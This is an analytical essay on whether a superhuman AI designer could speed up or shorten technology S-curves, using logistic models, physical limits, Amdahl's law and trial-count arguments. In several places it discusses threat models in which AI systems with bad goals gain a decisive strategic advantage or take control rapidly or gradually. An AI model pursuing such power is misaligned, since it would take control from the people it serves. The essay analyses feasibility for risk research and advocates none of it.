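# Whether superhuman designers shorten technology S-curves or only move faster along them

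## What a technology S-curve plots and what a better designer could change

A technology S-curve plots a technology's performance against the total effort spent improving it. Performance tends to rise slowly while engineers find out what works, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology nears a limit. Firms use the curve to judge how much further an established technology can improve.

A superhuman designer is an AI system, or many working together, that does design and research better or faster than the best human teams. In discussions of AI risk, some people use S-curves to argue that such a designer could not gain overwhelming power through fields already near the top of their curves, because it would find little left to improve. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the designer would accumulate effort faster, get more out of each unit of effort, or move to a technology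 with a higher limit.

### Foster's curve, and why effort is on the horizontal axis

Phthalic anhydride is an industrial chemical used in paint thickeners and soft plastics, and one way to make it starts from naphthalene. In *Technology Dynamics*, an MIT lecture, Murray (2008) traces the work on that process. Scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms spent some 100 man-years on it between 1940 and 1958, and performance improved steadily. They spent another 70 man-years between 1958 and 1972 but achieved little, and progress eventually stopped. It slowed because the process was nearing its limit, not because effort flagged, since the pace of work only fell from about five and a half man-years a year to five. Another raw material, orthoxylene, had a higher limit, yielding up to 1.4 pounds of product per pound compared with 1.2 for naphthalene, but its price cancelled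 the benefit until oil refiners began to supply more of it in the early 1960s.

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, made the S-curve a standard tool for studying innovation with his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). According to *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020), his contribution was to join two lines of research. One held that most invention follows a structured path within a single technical approach and only rarely opens a new path. The other dealt with how organisations divide their work between exploration (learning about the unknown) and exploitation (using what they have learned). Together they explain the bends in the curve. Early effort goes into experiments and dead ends, so measured performance hardly moves. Then teams exploit their knowledge and gain a lot per unit of effort, until they have used up most of the improvements it allows.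 Foster drew such curves for technologies including artificial hearts, polymer chemicals and tyre cords.

Foster insisted that the horizontal axis should measure effort rather than time. In passages quoted in Farnam Street's *Innovation*, an essay on the book, he argues that progress comes from applying effort and that time by itself contributes nothing. A chart of performance against years therefore relies on a hidden assumption about the rate of effort. If competitors double their spending, the same technical progress takes half the time and the extrapolation fails, even though the relationship between effort and progress hasn't changed. Foster blamed most failed forecasts on this mistake. He also warned of the opposite illusion, in which a technology seems to have great potential left but is still advancing only because investment is growing rapidly.

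Later data support his second point. Plotted against time, many technologies show no S-curve. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports that they improve at roughly constant yearly rates, from 3.1% in the slowest fields to 65% in the fastest. But *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines the effort behind such trends. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and finds that the number is rising steeply while productivity falls. The doubling of computer chip density known as Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Citing the same research, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of effective researchers worldwide rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed about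 constant. Progress in disk drives also looks different when plotted against effort instead of time.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) holds instead that the level of effort in a field is not important to its rate of progress, which depends at least partly on technical structure, such as how strongly the components of a design interact. If so, a designer who only worked harder would gain little. But the claim rests on the levels of effort that fields have actually received, and nobody has observed a mature field suddenly receiving ten times its usual effort. The claim is therefore a reason to doubt that progress speeds up in proportion to effort, but a weaker reason to think that a very large jump in effort would have no effect.

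The vertical axis also needs care, because a product can be at the limit on one measure and have plenty of room to improve on another that turns out to matter more. Foster gives the example of detergent makers in the 1950s, who had got clothes about as clean as they could get. Procter & Gamble then added optical brighteners, which made fabric look brighter without removing more dirt, and customers loved it.

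### The logistic curve

Forecasters most often draw the S with one of two formulas, the logistic curve or the Gompertz curve, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). Biologists had long used S-curves for populations and bacterial growth. The logistic form is

P(E) = L / (1 + exp(−k(E − E0)))

E is the total effort so far, measured for instance in researcher-years, and P(E) is the performance reached with that effort. L is the limit that performance approaches but never reaches. E0 is the midpoint, the amount of effort at which performance is half of L and the curve is steepest. The larger the steepness k, the less effort each gain in performance takes. The function exp is the exponential function.

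Time does not appear in the formula. To bring it in, let r be the effort rate, the amount of effort that goes into the technology each year. The yearly gain in performance is then

dP/dt = k × r × P × (1 − P/L)

The last factor is the remaining gap between performance and the limit L, as a fraction of L. It is close to 1 at the start, when performance grows almost exponentially, and falls towards zero as performance approaches L, where even a large effort adds very little performance.

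A better designer could change r, k or L. Raising r means doing more of the same work each year, which moves the technology faster along the same curve. Raising k means achieving each gain with less effort, by choosing better experiments or wasting fewer prototypes, which shortens the curve. Raising L means moving to another curve, usually by adopting a different working principle. Foster similarly distinguished a company's efficiency (the slope of its present curve) from its effectiveness (its choice of curve). He thought a firm defending an old technology could seldom raise its efficiency by more than about 50%, while a rival on a new curve might raise its productivity ten times faster.

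### Ten times the effort, or a steeper curve

Suppose a technology stands at 10% of its limit and its developers want to reach 90%. Solving the logistic formula for E gives the effort at which performance is a fraction p of the limit:

E = E0 + (1/k) × ln(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm is ln 9, or 2.197, at 90% and −2.197 at 10%. The difference is 4.39, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k units of effort, or 4.39/(k × r) years. For illustration, let k be 0.1 per thousand researcher-years and r be one thousand researcher-years a year.

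| Change | Effort from 10% to 90% of L | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43,900 researcher-years | 44 years |
| Ten times r | 43,900 researcher-years | 4.4 years |
| Twice k | 22,000 researcher-years | 22 years |
| Ten times k | 4,390 researcher-years | 4.4 years |

Multiplying either r or k by ten gives the same 4.4 years, because yearly gains depend on k and r only through their product. Two developers who start from the same performance, with the same limit and the same k × r, will follow the same curve over time. A plot of performance by year therefore cannot show whether the technology improved through more effort or through better use of it. The Gompertz curve, which is steepest at 37% of its limit instead of 50%, changes the constant from 4.39 to 3.08, but k and r still matter only as a product.

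The two cases do differ in the effort column. A designer with ten times the r still has to do all the researcher-years of work that the original climb took, including the experiments and the building, and has to find a way to do it ten times faster. A designer with ten times the k needs to do only a tenth of that work.

Ten times as many researchers may also raise r less than tenfold. In the growth model of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an immediate tenfold speedup in technological progress takes about 21.5 times the research input, because returns diminish when more people work at the same time. By the same relation, ten times as many researchers would make progress about 5.6 times faster, and the climb in the example would take nearly eight years. Copies of an AI system might duplicate one another's work more than people do, or less, and the example doesn't show which.

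k is also unlikely to stay fixed. The eighteenfold rise that Bloom and colleagues found would fit a single logistic curve with constant k only if chip density had come too close to its limit to double again. More plausibly, k fell along the way, or the industry climbed a series of curves that together look like one.

Gans and colleagues make the deeper objection that the curve depends on the people climbing it. They compare two electric-car firms that both bet on lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place hurried to market with cars with batteries that drivers could swap at stations, sold fewer than 1,500 of them, and went into liquidation in 2013 after investments of more than $1 billion. Tesla explored for longer and had a mainstream car by 2018. On their account, each firm traced its own S-curve from a range of possible ones, and exploring for longer leads to a higher plateau.

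Two firms that differed in so many ways are weak evidence. Gans and colleagues describe an experiment by Gustavo Manso and Florian Ederer that gives clearer evidence. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could try different locations, recipes and prices. Among those whose pay depended on profit throughout, 40% found the most profitable location. Among those whose pay depended only on profit in the second half, which left them free to fail early on, 80% found it. Both groups had the same opportunity, so the difference came from how they searched. A technology's recorded performance may likewise level off some way below L because of how people searched, and a designer who searched better could then improve it without changing the approach.

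Once performance is close to L, though, raising k or r doesn't help much. From 90% of the limit, performance can improve by a factor of at most 1.11. In the example, going from 90% to 99% takes another 24 years, or 2.4 years with ten times the r, and improves performance by only a tenth. Speed is worth more to a designer who switches to a new approach with a higher limit. Suppose the new approach has the same k and twice the limit, and starts at 10% of its limit, which is a fifth of the old limit. It reaches the old limit after 22 years of ordinary effort, or 2.2 years with ten times the r, and half of its own range is still ahead.

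### Limits, headroom and decisive advantage

L can stand for either a limit of nature or a limit of an approach. A limit of nature follows from physical law and holds for every approach that meets the limit's stated conditions. A limit of an approach is the best that one approach, such as the piston engine or the single-junction solar cell, can achieve, and an approach with a different working principle may exceed it. Murray notes that the limits at the top of an S-curve come from broad technical choices, which makes them limits of an approach.

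Phthalic anhydride has both kinds of limit. The industrial reaction turns one molecule of naphthalene, which has ten carbon atoms, into one molecule of phthalic anhydride, which has eight, and burns off the other two. This limits the yield to about 1.16 pounds per pound of naphthalene, which Murray rounds to 1.2, but the limit is specific to this reaction. A reaction that wasted no carbon would yield about 1.44 pounds, and no designer could do better with a process that takes all its carbon from naphthalene, because atoms are conserved. Even experts can misjudge such limits. In 1902 the astronomer Simon Newcomb called heavier-than-air flight impractical, "if not utterly impossible", shortly before the Wright brothers flew.

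Headroom is the distance between present performance and a given limit. Its size depends on the limit chosen, so a field can have almost no headroom under its current approach but a great deal under the laws of physics. A mature domain is one whose best designs have little headroom left under the current approach.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in 2014. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". It also proposes a stricter definition, under which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The advantage is always relative to the rest of the world. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner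 dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. For the lower bar, Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses the term major strategic advantage, which means an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society.

A limit on performance therefore does not by itself limit power, because the outcome of a contest depends on how the two sides' technologies compare and when each side has them. The questions to settle are whether a superhuman designer would shorten technology S-curves or only move faster along them, and whether either change, or a switch to a curve with a higher limit, could give the designer a decisive strategic advantage before its rivals catch up.

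## The argument that physical limits cap every designer

The simplest reason to think that a superhuman designer could not gain a decisive advantage is that it would find too little left to improve. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Many of the technologies that matter for power are mature.
2. The limits on those technologies hold for any intelligence.
3. So a superhuman designer can improve them only slightly.
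4. A decisive strategic advantage needs large improvements.
5. So superhuman design does not give a decisive strategic advantage in those fields.

The claim that many technologies are mature is historical, and checking it requires comparing the best existing designs in each field with a limit. The claim that limits hold for any intelligence is physical. A motor that turns 90% of its electricity into motion can never do twice as well, whoever designs it, because no machine puts out more energy than it takes in. The claim that a decisive advantage needs large improvements is strategic and depends on what wins contests. Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions.

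The argument as worded is incomplete, because a technology can be mature under its current approach and still be far from its limit of nature, the only kind of limit that constrains every designer. A defender has to show either that the technologies in question are close to their limits of nature or that no designer would find a better approach in time to matter.

Even a sound version of the argument from physical limits would address only part of the case for AI takeover. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022; "x-risk" means existential risk) describes two ways AI systems with bad goals might take control. They might destroy humanity rapidly, perhaps through extremely powerful technology design or strategic scheming, or gradually accumulate power and resources until they controlled the future. Limits on technology bear mainly on the rapid route, because AI systems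 could gain power gradually with the same technology as everyone else, by earning more money and making better decisions.

Defenders of the case for AI risk can often adjust it to meet an objection. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace point by point, and contend that existing work already answers her objections or that they don't apply to a slightly different version of the case. Defenders could avoid the argument from limits altogether by dropping the assumption that AI systems need better technology than people have.

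### Tasks with little headroom and tasks with a lot

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, raises the question of limits without endorsing the argument. She lists headroom among the gaps in the case for AI risk, meaning places where she does not know what completes the reasoning, though someone else might. AI systems can vastly outperform people at a task only if there is plenty of room for improvement above the human level. As far as she knows, how much room there is in the fields that matter is an open question. She guesses "a lot", but says this isn't obvious.

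She describes three kinds of task with little headroom. In the first, people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. No machine can beat a careful human player at tic-tac-toe, because perfect play on both sides ends in a draw, and she puts extracting calories from fuel in the same group. In the second, people already get most of the available value. She estimates that forks are already 95% as good as they can be, so machines might improve them more than twice as fast as human designers do but could never make one twice as good. In the third, better performance quickly becomes intractable, as with certain computing problems or forecasts of chaotic systems like the weather.

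A weather forecast has no ceiling as plain as the fork's, but extending it quickly becomes difficult. Suppose that small errors double every two days. If e is the error in today's measurements and A is the largest error a user will accept, the forecast stays useful for 2 × log2(A/e) days. Cutting e to a tenth adds 6.6 days, and each further 6.6 days requires another tenfold cut. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would therefore add only about 20 days, though these would be valuable. In tasks of this kind, progress is limited by the resources needed to improve accuracy, and greater intelligence helps only so far as it reduces the resources needed for the next tenfold gain.

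Grace sketches how the world might look if headroom were small. Much better advertisements would soon meet much better resistance. Superb AI prosecutors would face superb AI defence lawyers, so trials would turn out as they did before. Better commercial decisions would add some value everywhere, but most products would already be nearly as good as they could be. Science would have a short golden age while researchers made the newly reachable discoveries. After that, it would be very fast only where thinking had been the main bottleneck, which she says is not the case in medicine.

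She also lists four kinds of task where a lot of headroom seems likely:

- Competitive tasks, where the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's, so that doing a little better keeps paying for as long as the opponent fights back.
- Tasks where doing the work twice as fast is twice as good, and where thinking time sets the speed.
- Tasks where there is reason to believe that the best possible performance is far beyond anything seen so far. She suggests that theory might show this for chess, but says she doesn't know.
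- Tasks that people do by very inefficient methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so someone could perhaps have predicted before calculators existed that machines would do arithmetic much faster.

War, espionage and politics are all competitive, so her classification puts the activities closest to a takeover among those with plenty of headroom. This counts against using her low-headroom examples to argue that takeover is unlikely. She adds that in a zero-sum contest, AI systems could beat people without getting more out of the situation than people ever did, and that if every side invests, nobody ends up better off. But an AI system attempting a takeover would only need to beat people.

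There may be a lot of room to outplay an opponent but little room to improve equipment. One general can be far better than another even when their aircraft are about equally fast. The argument from limits is most plausible for machines, and the best evidence about machines comes from a debate about economic growth.

### Motors, pumps and solar cells

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues against expecting the world economy to grow orders of magnitude faster than it does today. One of his reasons is that many technologies cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient. Electric motors and pumps, he writes, tend to reach around 90% energy efficiency, and the best solar panels exceed 40%. He concludes that hard physical limits leave many technologies room for only marginal improvement.

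Most equipment in use is less efficient than these figures suggest. Large electric motors reach 90% or more, but many working pumps are well below that. Solar devices that exceed 40% stack several light-absorbing layers and usually use lenses or mirrors to concentrate sunlight, whereas an ordinary rooftop panel converts a little over 20%. Since no device can deliver more energy than it receives, a motor at 90% can improve by a factor of at most 1.11, a solar cell at 40% by at most 2.5, and a rooftop panel at 22% by at most 4.5. The true limits for solar devices are somewhat lower. Vinding is therefore right that none of these devices can improve tenfold, but only the motor is close enough to its limit for its remaining gains to be called "marginal".

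His evidence supports his own conclusion about economic growth better than it supports a conclusion about takeover. The economy cannot grow a hundredfold in a few years unless many technologies improve together, so a long list of technologies that cannot improve much is a good reason to doubt such growth. But a decisive advantage might come from a single technology. To rule that out, a defender of the argument would have to show that there are no important exceptions, and a list of motors, pumps and solar cells is not enough to establish that. The list also consists of machines that engineers have worked on for generations, where one would expect little room for improvement.

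Vinding himself describes an exception. In a related essay he quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated the physical limits of a one-kilogram computer. Lloyd's ordinary computer performs 10^10 operations a second on 10^10 bits, and his ultimate one performs 10^51 operations a second on 10^31 bits, about forty orders of magnitude faster. If speed doubled every two years, reaching that limit would take about 250 years. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that such growth would continue for so long, and practical limits on engineering and cost probably lie far below the ones he calculated. Vinding also notes that silicon transistors are already approaching their physical limits and that nobody knows whether another technology will take over. Computing as a whole may therefore be far from the limit that binds every designer, even if silicon chips are mature.

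A cap on efficiency doesn't cap quantity either. Another calculation that Vinding cites, by the physicist Tom Murphy, assumes that the world's energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, people would have to cover all of Earth's land with solar panels in less than 350 years. That is soon by historical standards, but energy use could grow by a factor of up to about three thousand by then. A developer whose motors are no better than anyone else's might still build ten times as many. The claim that a superhuman designer can make only slight improvements to a technology is about the performance of each unit. Anyone who uses it to draw conclusions about power has to explain why the number of units would not grow.

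### Why a lead shrinks near the limit

The argument becomes more exact, and more persuasive, when two developers are climbing the same logistic curve. Let x = k(E − E0) be a developer's position on the curve, which is zero at the midpoint. Its performance as a fraction of the limit L is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Now let the follower be at x and the leader d units further on. The leader's performance divided by the follower's is

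R = (1 + exp(−x)) / (1 + exp(−x − d))

R is close to exp(d) low on the curve, where both exponentials are much larger than 1, and close to 1 high on the curve, where both are tiny. A lead of two units, which is 20 years of work at the ordinary pace in the previous section's example, gives an R of about 7.4 low on the curve.

| Follower's position x | Follower, % of L | Leader two units ahead, % of L | Leader ÷ follower | Limit ÷ follower |
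|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 55.6 |
| −2 | 11.9 | 50.0 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 0 (midpoint) | 50.0 | 88.1 | 1.76 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 98.2 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 99.8 | 1.016 | 1.018 |

The lead in effort is the same in every row, but it makes the leader 6.6 times better at the bottom of the table's range and 1.6% better at the top. The last column shows the ratio for a leader with unlimited effort, who would be only 1.8% better than a follower at 98.2% of the limit.

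This version of the argument needs fewer assumptions about AI than any other. A sceptic can grant that the designer is arbitrarily intelligent, runs perfect experiments, wastes nothing and has been at work for a thousand years. None of this changes the last column, which depends only on how close the follower already is to the limit. Other reasons for doubting a rapid takeover depend more on what the AI is like. Grace, for example, points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that having the brilliant John von Neumann on the project did not reduce it to an afternoon. That is a reason to think one slightly superhuman AI system would not outdo a whole society, but it loses its force against a system that can do as much work as a society, whereas the argument from the shrinking lead still applies.

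The argument also holds if the leader keeps progressing faster than the follower. If both developers in the example start at 90% of the limit and the leader progresses ten times as fast, its performance advantage peaks at just under 8% in less than three years, then declines as the follower catches up. But if both start at 10% of the limit, the same leader is about six times better after four and a half years, still twice as good after 22 years, and 11% better after 44. The result depends on where the two developers start, so the argument relies heavily on the historical claim that important technologies are mature.

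Two developers can have nearly equal performance even when one fails far more often than the other. Suppose that performance is the share of incoming missiles that a defence system stops, with a limit of 100%. In the last row of the table, the follower stops 98.2% and the leader 99.75%, which is only 1.6% more. But the follower lets through 1.8% of the missiles and the leader 0.25%, about a seventh as many. As both developers approach the limit on a logistic curve, the ratio of their performances approaches 1, while the ratio of the follower's shortfall to the leader's, (1 + exp(x + d)) / (1 + exp(x)), grows towards exp(d). A defender of the argument therefore has to say which measure matters in the contest at hand.

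### Whether a flat curve shows a limit

The calculation above requires the follower to be close to L. People often judge a technology mature because its progress has levelled off, but a curve can flatten well before it gets close to L.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen compared the points at which different disk-drive manufacturers stopped making progress on individual components, such as the heads that read and write data. Firms working with the same component technology reached plateaus at levels nearly ten times apart. Neither a law of nature nor the component technology itself stopped the firms with the low plateaus, since other firms went on improving the same component. Christensen suggested that a forecast of maturity could be self-fulfilling, because engineers who believe that a component has little room left to improve move on to its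 successor, and the old component then stops improving because nobody is working on it.

A mistake of that size would greatly change the calculation. If a firm's component had levelled off at 10% of its real limit, L, the firm's engineers might well believe they were near the top of the curve, where a rival ten times as fast could get at most a few per cent ahead. In fact, the same rival could become six times better without changing the approach.

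Christensen also found that firms that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over firms that kept improving the old ones. This supports the sceptics, since it suggests that being first onto a higher curve may be worth less than it seems. But he compared competitors with broadly similar abilities in a single market. A superhuman designer would be far better than its competitors, and its advantage could take forms other than sales.

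Disk drives could be an unusual case. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets. They found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump, rather than follow a single S-curve. An observer who mistook one of those flat periods for the top of the curve would have declared the technology mature shortly before a large improvement.

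In a follow-up, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model and tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, car batteries and computer printers. The model predicts the size of a technology's next improvement and the wait before it arrives. Both predictions combine the technology's own record with the records of the others, and rely more on its own record as its improvements accumulate. When the researchers set aside the most recent five years of data for each technology, their model predicted them better than traditional models did, including the Gompertz curve and the Bass model, which forecasters use for the spread of new products. They also built versions of the S-curve models that could use the same additional information, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

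In this study, technologies with long average waits between improvements still improved in large steps, so a long pause does not by itself mean that little improvement is left. Flat years also had causes unrelated to any physical limit. The researchers recorded only the best product on sale, and they note that it often stayed the same because of production constraints, agreements between competitors, or regulation.

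The second detail also weakens the study as evidence against S-curves. Engineers may make steady progress in the laboratory that shows up as a jump when a firm releases a product. The data also track performance by year instead of by effort, so a decade in which nobody worked on a technology would look like a plateau. And a five-year forecast can't reveal much about where a technology will eventually stop. But the results do undermine the practice of inferring that a technology has reached its limit from a flat stretch in a chart of performance by year.

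*Demystifying Disruption*, another study by Sood and Tellis, covers 36 technologies from seven markets. The performance of rival technologies often crossed more than once. Some older technologies retook the lead after a newer one had overtaken them, so they had not reached their limits when they fell behind.

Researchers disagree about why technologies slow down, and Sood and colleagues collect several explanations. Foster suggested that maturing may be an innate feature of every technology. Others have blamed limits of scale or complexity, running out of useful ways to recombine existing parts, and firms abandoning a technology once they see others leaving it. A superhuman designer could not get round a true limit of scale, but it could easily resume work that firms had dropped. If people have run out of useful combinations, the designer could help only if there are good ones they haven't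 thought of.

### Measuring maturity against a calculated limit

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that trends are the wrong evidence. On this view, motors are mature because they are already 90% efficient and conservation of energy forbids more than 100%, however fast they have been improving. The defender would first derive the limit from physics, then state the conditions under which it holds, and then compare it with the best existing design. The limit divided by present performance gives the largest possible advantage, as in the last column of the table. Because this calculation doesn't use the trend, a plateau caused by neglect can't distort the result.

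The same method closes the gap between the argument's first two steps. If "mature" means close to a limit of nature, a new approach will not help the designer as long as it meets the conditions under which the limit holds. Those conditions need care, because new approaches have passed limits that turned out to apply only to the old ones.

Confident predictions of limits to growth have a poor record, so Vinding considers whether the physics itself could be wrong. He replies that the failed predictions rested on doubtful assumptions about food and natural resources, whereas limits on computation and energy rest on well-tested laws. He concedes that people escaped earlier limits through innovation and that something similar might happen again, but thinks it unlikely. He adds that the true limits could also be far tighter than current estimates. His confidence seems right for a law as secure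 as the conservation of energy. A better way to challenge the argument is to question which limit applies to a given technology.

The drawback of this reply is that fewer technologies count as mature. Motors still do, as do other machines that convert energy from one form to another with little loss. Rooftop solar panels are a doubtful case, because they could still improve several times over. Computing no longer counts, since the limit Lloyd calculated is about forty orders of magnitude away. Present performance in persuasion or military planning can't be compared with a limit, because nobody has worked out how well the best possible persuader or planner would do.

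## Whether a better designer needs fewer trials or only runs them faster

If a technology can still improve, how quickly a superhuman designer could improve it depends on what work remains. The designer would probably both move faster along the S-curve by thinking faster and shorten the curve by needing fewer experiments. So far, though, there is much better evidence that AI systems speed up work than that they reduce the number of trials needed.

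### Thinking, experiments and building

The effort that goes into a technology consists of thinking, experiments and building. Thinking includes theory, design, calculation and test planning. Experiments show whether a design works. Building means making the prototypes and test equipment, and later the factory.

A machine that thinks a hundred times as fast as people can't make cells divide sooner or bearings wear out faster, so each experiment takes as long as before unless someone invents a quicker test. But it may need fewer experiments, replacing some with calculations and skipping others that aren't worth running. Building would speed up only partly, because better plans and robots would save time but concrete still has to set and parts still have to arrive.

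In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", much as economists study how much a business gains from one more worker or machine. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a very intelligent system could likewise be limited by something other than intelligence. Amodei lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, restrictions imposed by people and their laws, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

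Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He also expects some of the limits on it to loosen with time. At first a system might have to wait for animal experiments that it can't speed up, but it might later replace them by learning the same things from cells in a dish.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

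speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new total time as a fraction of the old. If thinking takes up 60% of a project and becomes 100 times faster, the new time is 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of the old, and the whole project goes about 2.46 times faster. If thinking takes up 90%, the project goes about 9.2 times faster. Even instant thinking would only raise these figures to 2.5 and 10. The 44-year climb from 10% to 90% of a limit in the earlier example would take about 18 years if thinking were 60% of the work, and just under five if it were 90%.

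Needing fewer trials matters most to a designer who already thinks fast. A hypothetical ten-year project has six years of thinking, three of experiments and one of building prototypes, and every trial needs its own prototype.

| Change | Thinking | Experiments | Building | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 3 years | 1 year | 10 years | 1 |
| Half the trials | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.25 |
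| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.06 | 3 | 1 | 4.06 | 2.5 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, half the trials | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 4.9 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, a tenth of the trials | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 22 |

Halving the trials shortens the ordinary project by only a fifth, but it shortens the fast thinker's project by almost half, because trials take up nearly all of the remaining time.

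A fast thinker can also use some of its speed to reduce the number of trials. Suppose it does ten times as much thinking as people would have done. The thinking then takes 0.6 years instead of 0.06, but if it halves the number of trials, the project takes 2.6 years instead of 4.06. Thinking faster and needing fewer trials are therefore not entirely separate abilities. How many trials the extra thinking can save depends on how much there is to learn from existing data.

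Amdahl's formula assumes that the parts of the process stay the same and run one after another. But a laboratory could run many tests at once, or start building one component while still testing another. It could also spend its money differently. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out what happens in that case. He treats research as a large set of tasks, divided between people and machines, in which the slowest hold back the rest.

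Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and the bottlenecks are as strong as in Amdahl's law. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress in Jones's model would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's formula gives only 1.5 for a third of the work. The other factor of 1.5 comes from moving the money once spent on machines to the tasks that people do. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes, centrifuges and buildings, progress in Jones's model is only 1.44 times as fast.

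In this model AI achieves much more by taking over tasks from people. If people keep a share ρ of their present research tasks and the machines become infinitely productive at all the others, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

1 / (2ρ/3)²

The factor is 4 if AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks and 225 if it takes over 90%. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over roughly half of the tasks, no matter how good it is at each one.

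These results depend heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones relies partly on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the typical field behaved about as Amdahl's law would predict. But they compared teams of people rather than machines of different quality, so the study is indirect evidence about AI. Jones adds that his own computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

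### How many trials a designer can avoid

Sometimes a calculation can rule out a whole class of experiments. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. He worked out from an equation for rocket motion that liquid fuels would be good enough and that gunpowder would not. In that equation, the ratio of a rocket's fuelled mass to its empty mass is exp(v/u), where v is the speed it has to gain and u is its exhaust speed. To gain 8 kilometres a second, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second has to weigh 7.4 times as much with fuel as without. With an exhaust speed of 2, it has to weigh 55 times as much, which leaves almost nothing for the structure. Engineers could therefore rule out gunpowder without building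 a spacecraft that used it, but they still needed decades of tests to make liquid-fuelled engines that worked, because the equation doesn't show how to keep an engine from exploding.

When theory can't give the answer, a better designer can still choose its tests well. Suppose an alloy turns brittle when it contains too much of an additive, and engineers want to find the highest safe level out of 1,000. Each test takes two weeks and shows only whether one level is safe.

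| Strategy | Tests | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up one level at a time | about 500 on average | about 500 | 19 years |
| Halve the range each time | 10 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| Run nine evenly spaced tests at once | 27 | 3 | 6 weeks |
| Run every test at once | 999 | 1 | 2 weeks |
| Narrow the range to 32 levels by theory, then halve it each time | 5 | 5 | 10 weeks |

Running tests side by side saves time but takes more tests, because the results of one can't guide the choice of others in the same round. The designer moves faster along the curve but uses more effort. Halving the range saves both time and effort.

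The largest saving in the table, from 500 tests to ten, comes from repeatedly halving the range, which any competent engineer would do. Without other information, even a superhuman designer can't guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. To do better, it needs knowledge from elsewhere or a test that reveals more than a yes or a no. Real design problems have thousands of interacting variables, and people search them much less efficiently, so a superhuman designer may have far more to gain there. But even in those problems, the first improvements in method probably save the most trials.

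Random variation between tests sets another floor. Suppose that engineers want to know whether a new design is better than an old one. If results typically vary by σ from test to test and the true difference is d, they need about

n = 8σ²/d²

tests of each design for the difference to stand out at twice its random error. If σ is 2 percentage points, an improvement of 2 points takes eight tests of each design. An improvement of 0.2 points takes 800. As a technology nears its limit, the remaining improvements get smaller, and by this formula each tenfold reduction in their size means a hundredfold increase in testing. A clever designer could build a more precise instrument or compare designs under better-matched conditions. Thinking harder about the same noisy results would help less.

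Simulation can replace tests when engineers know the physics well and have enough computing power to apply it. They can't reliably use it to pick the better of two designs when the model's errors are larger than the difference between them. Engineers in many established fields already simulate a design long before they build it, so a superhuman designer would only eliminate the tests that those engineers could have replaced with simulation but didn't.

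Replacing one kind of experiment may not shorten the whole project much. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise determine through slow laboratory work, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But Jones points out that developing a drug also involves finding a compound that acts on the protein strongly enough and with few side effects, then testing it in cells, animals and people. He concludes that radical gains at one important task have not by themselves sped up work on the larger problem much.

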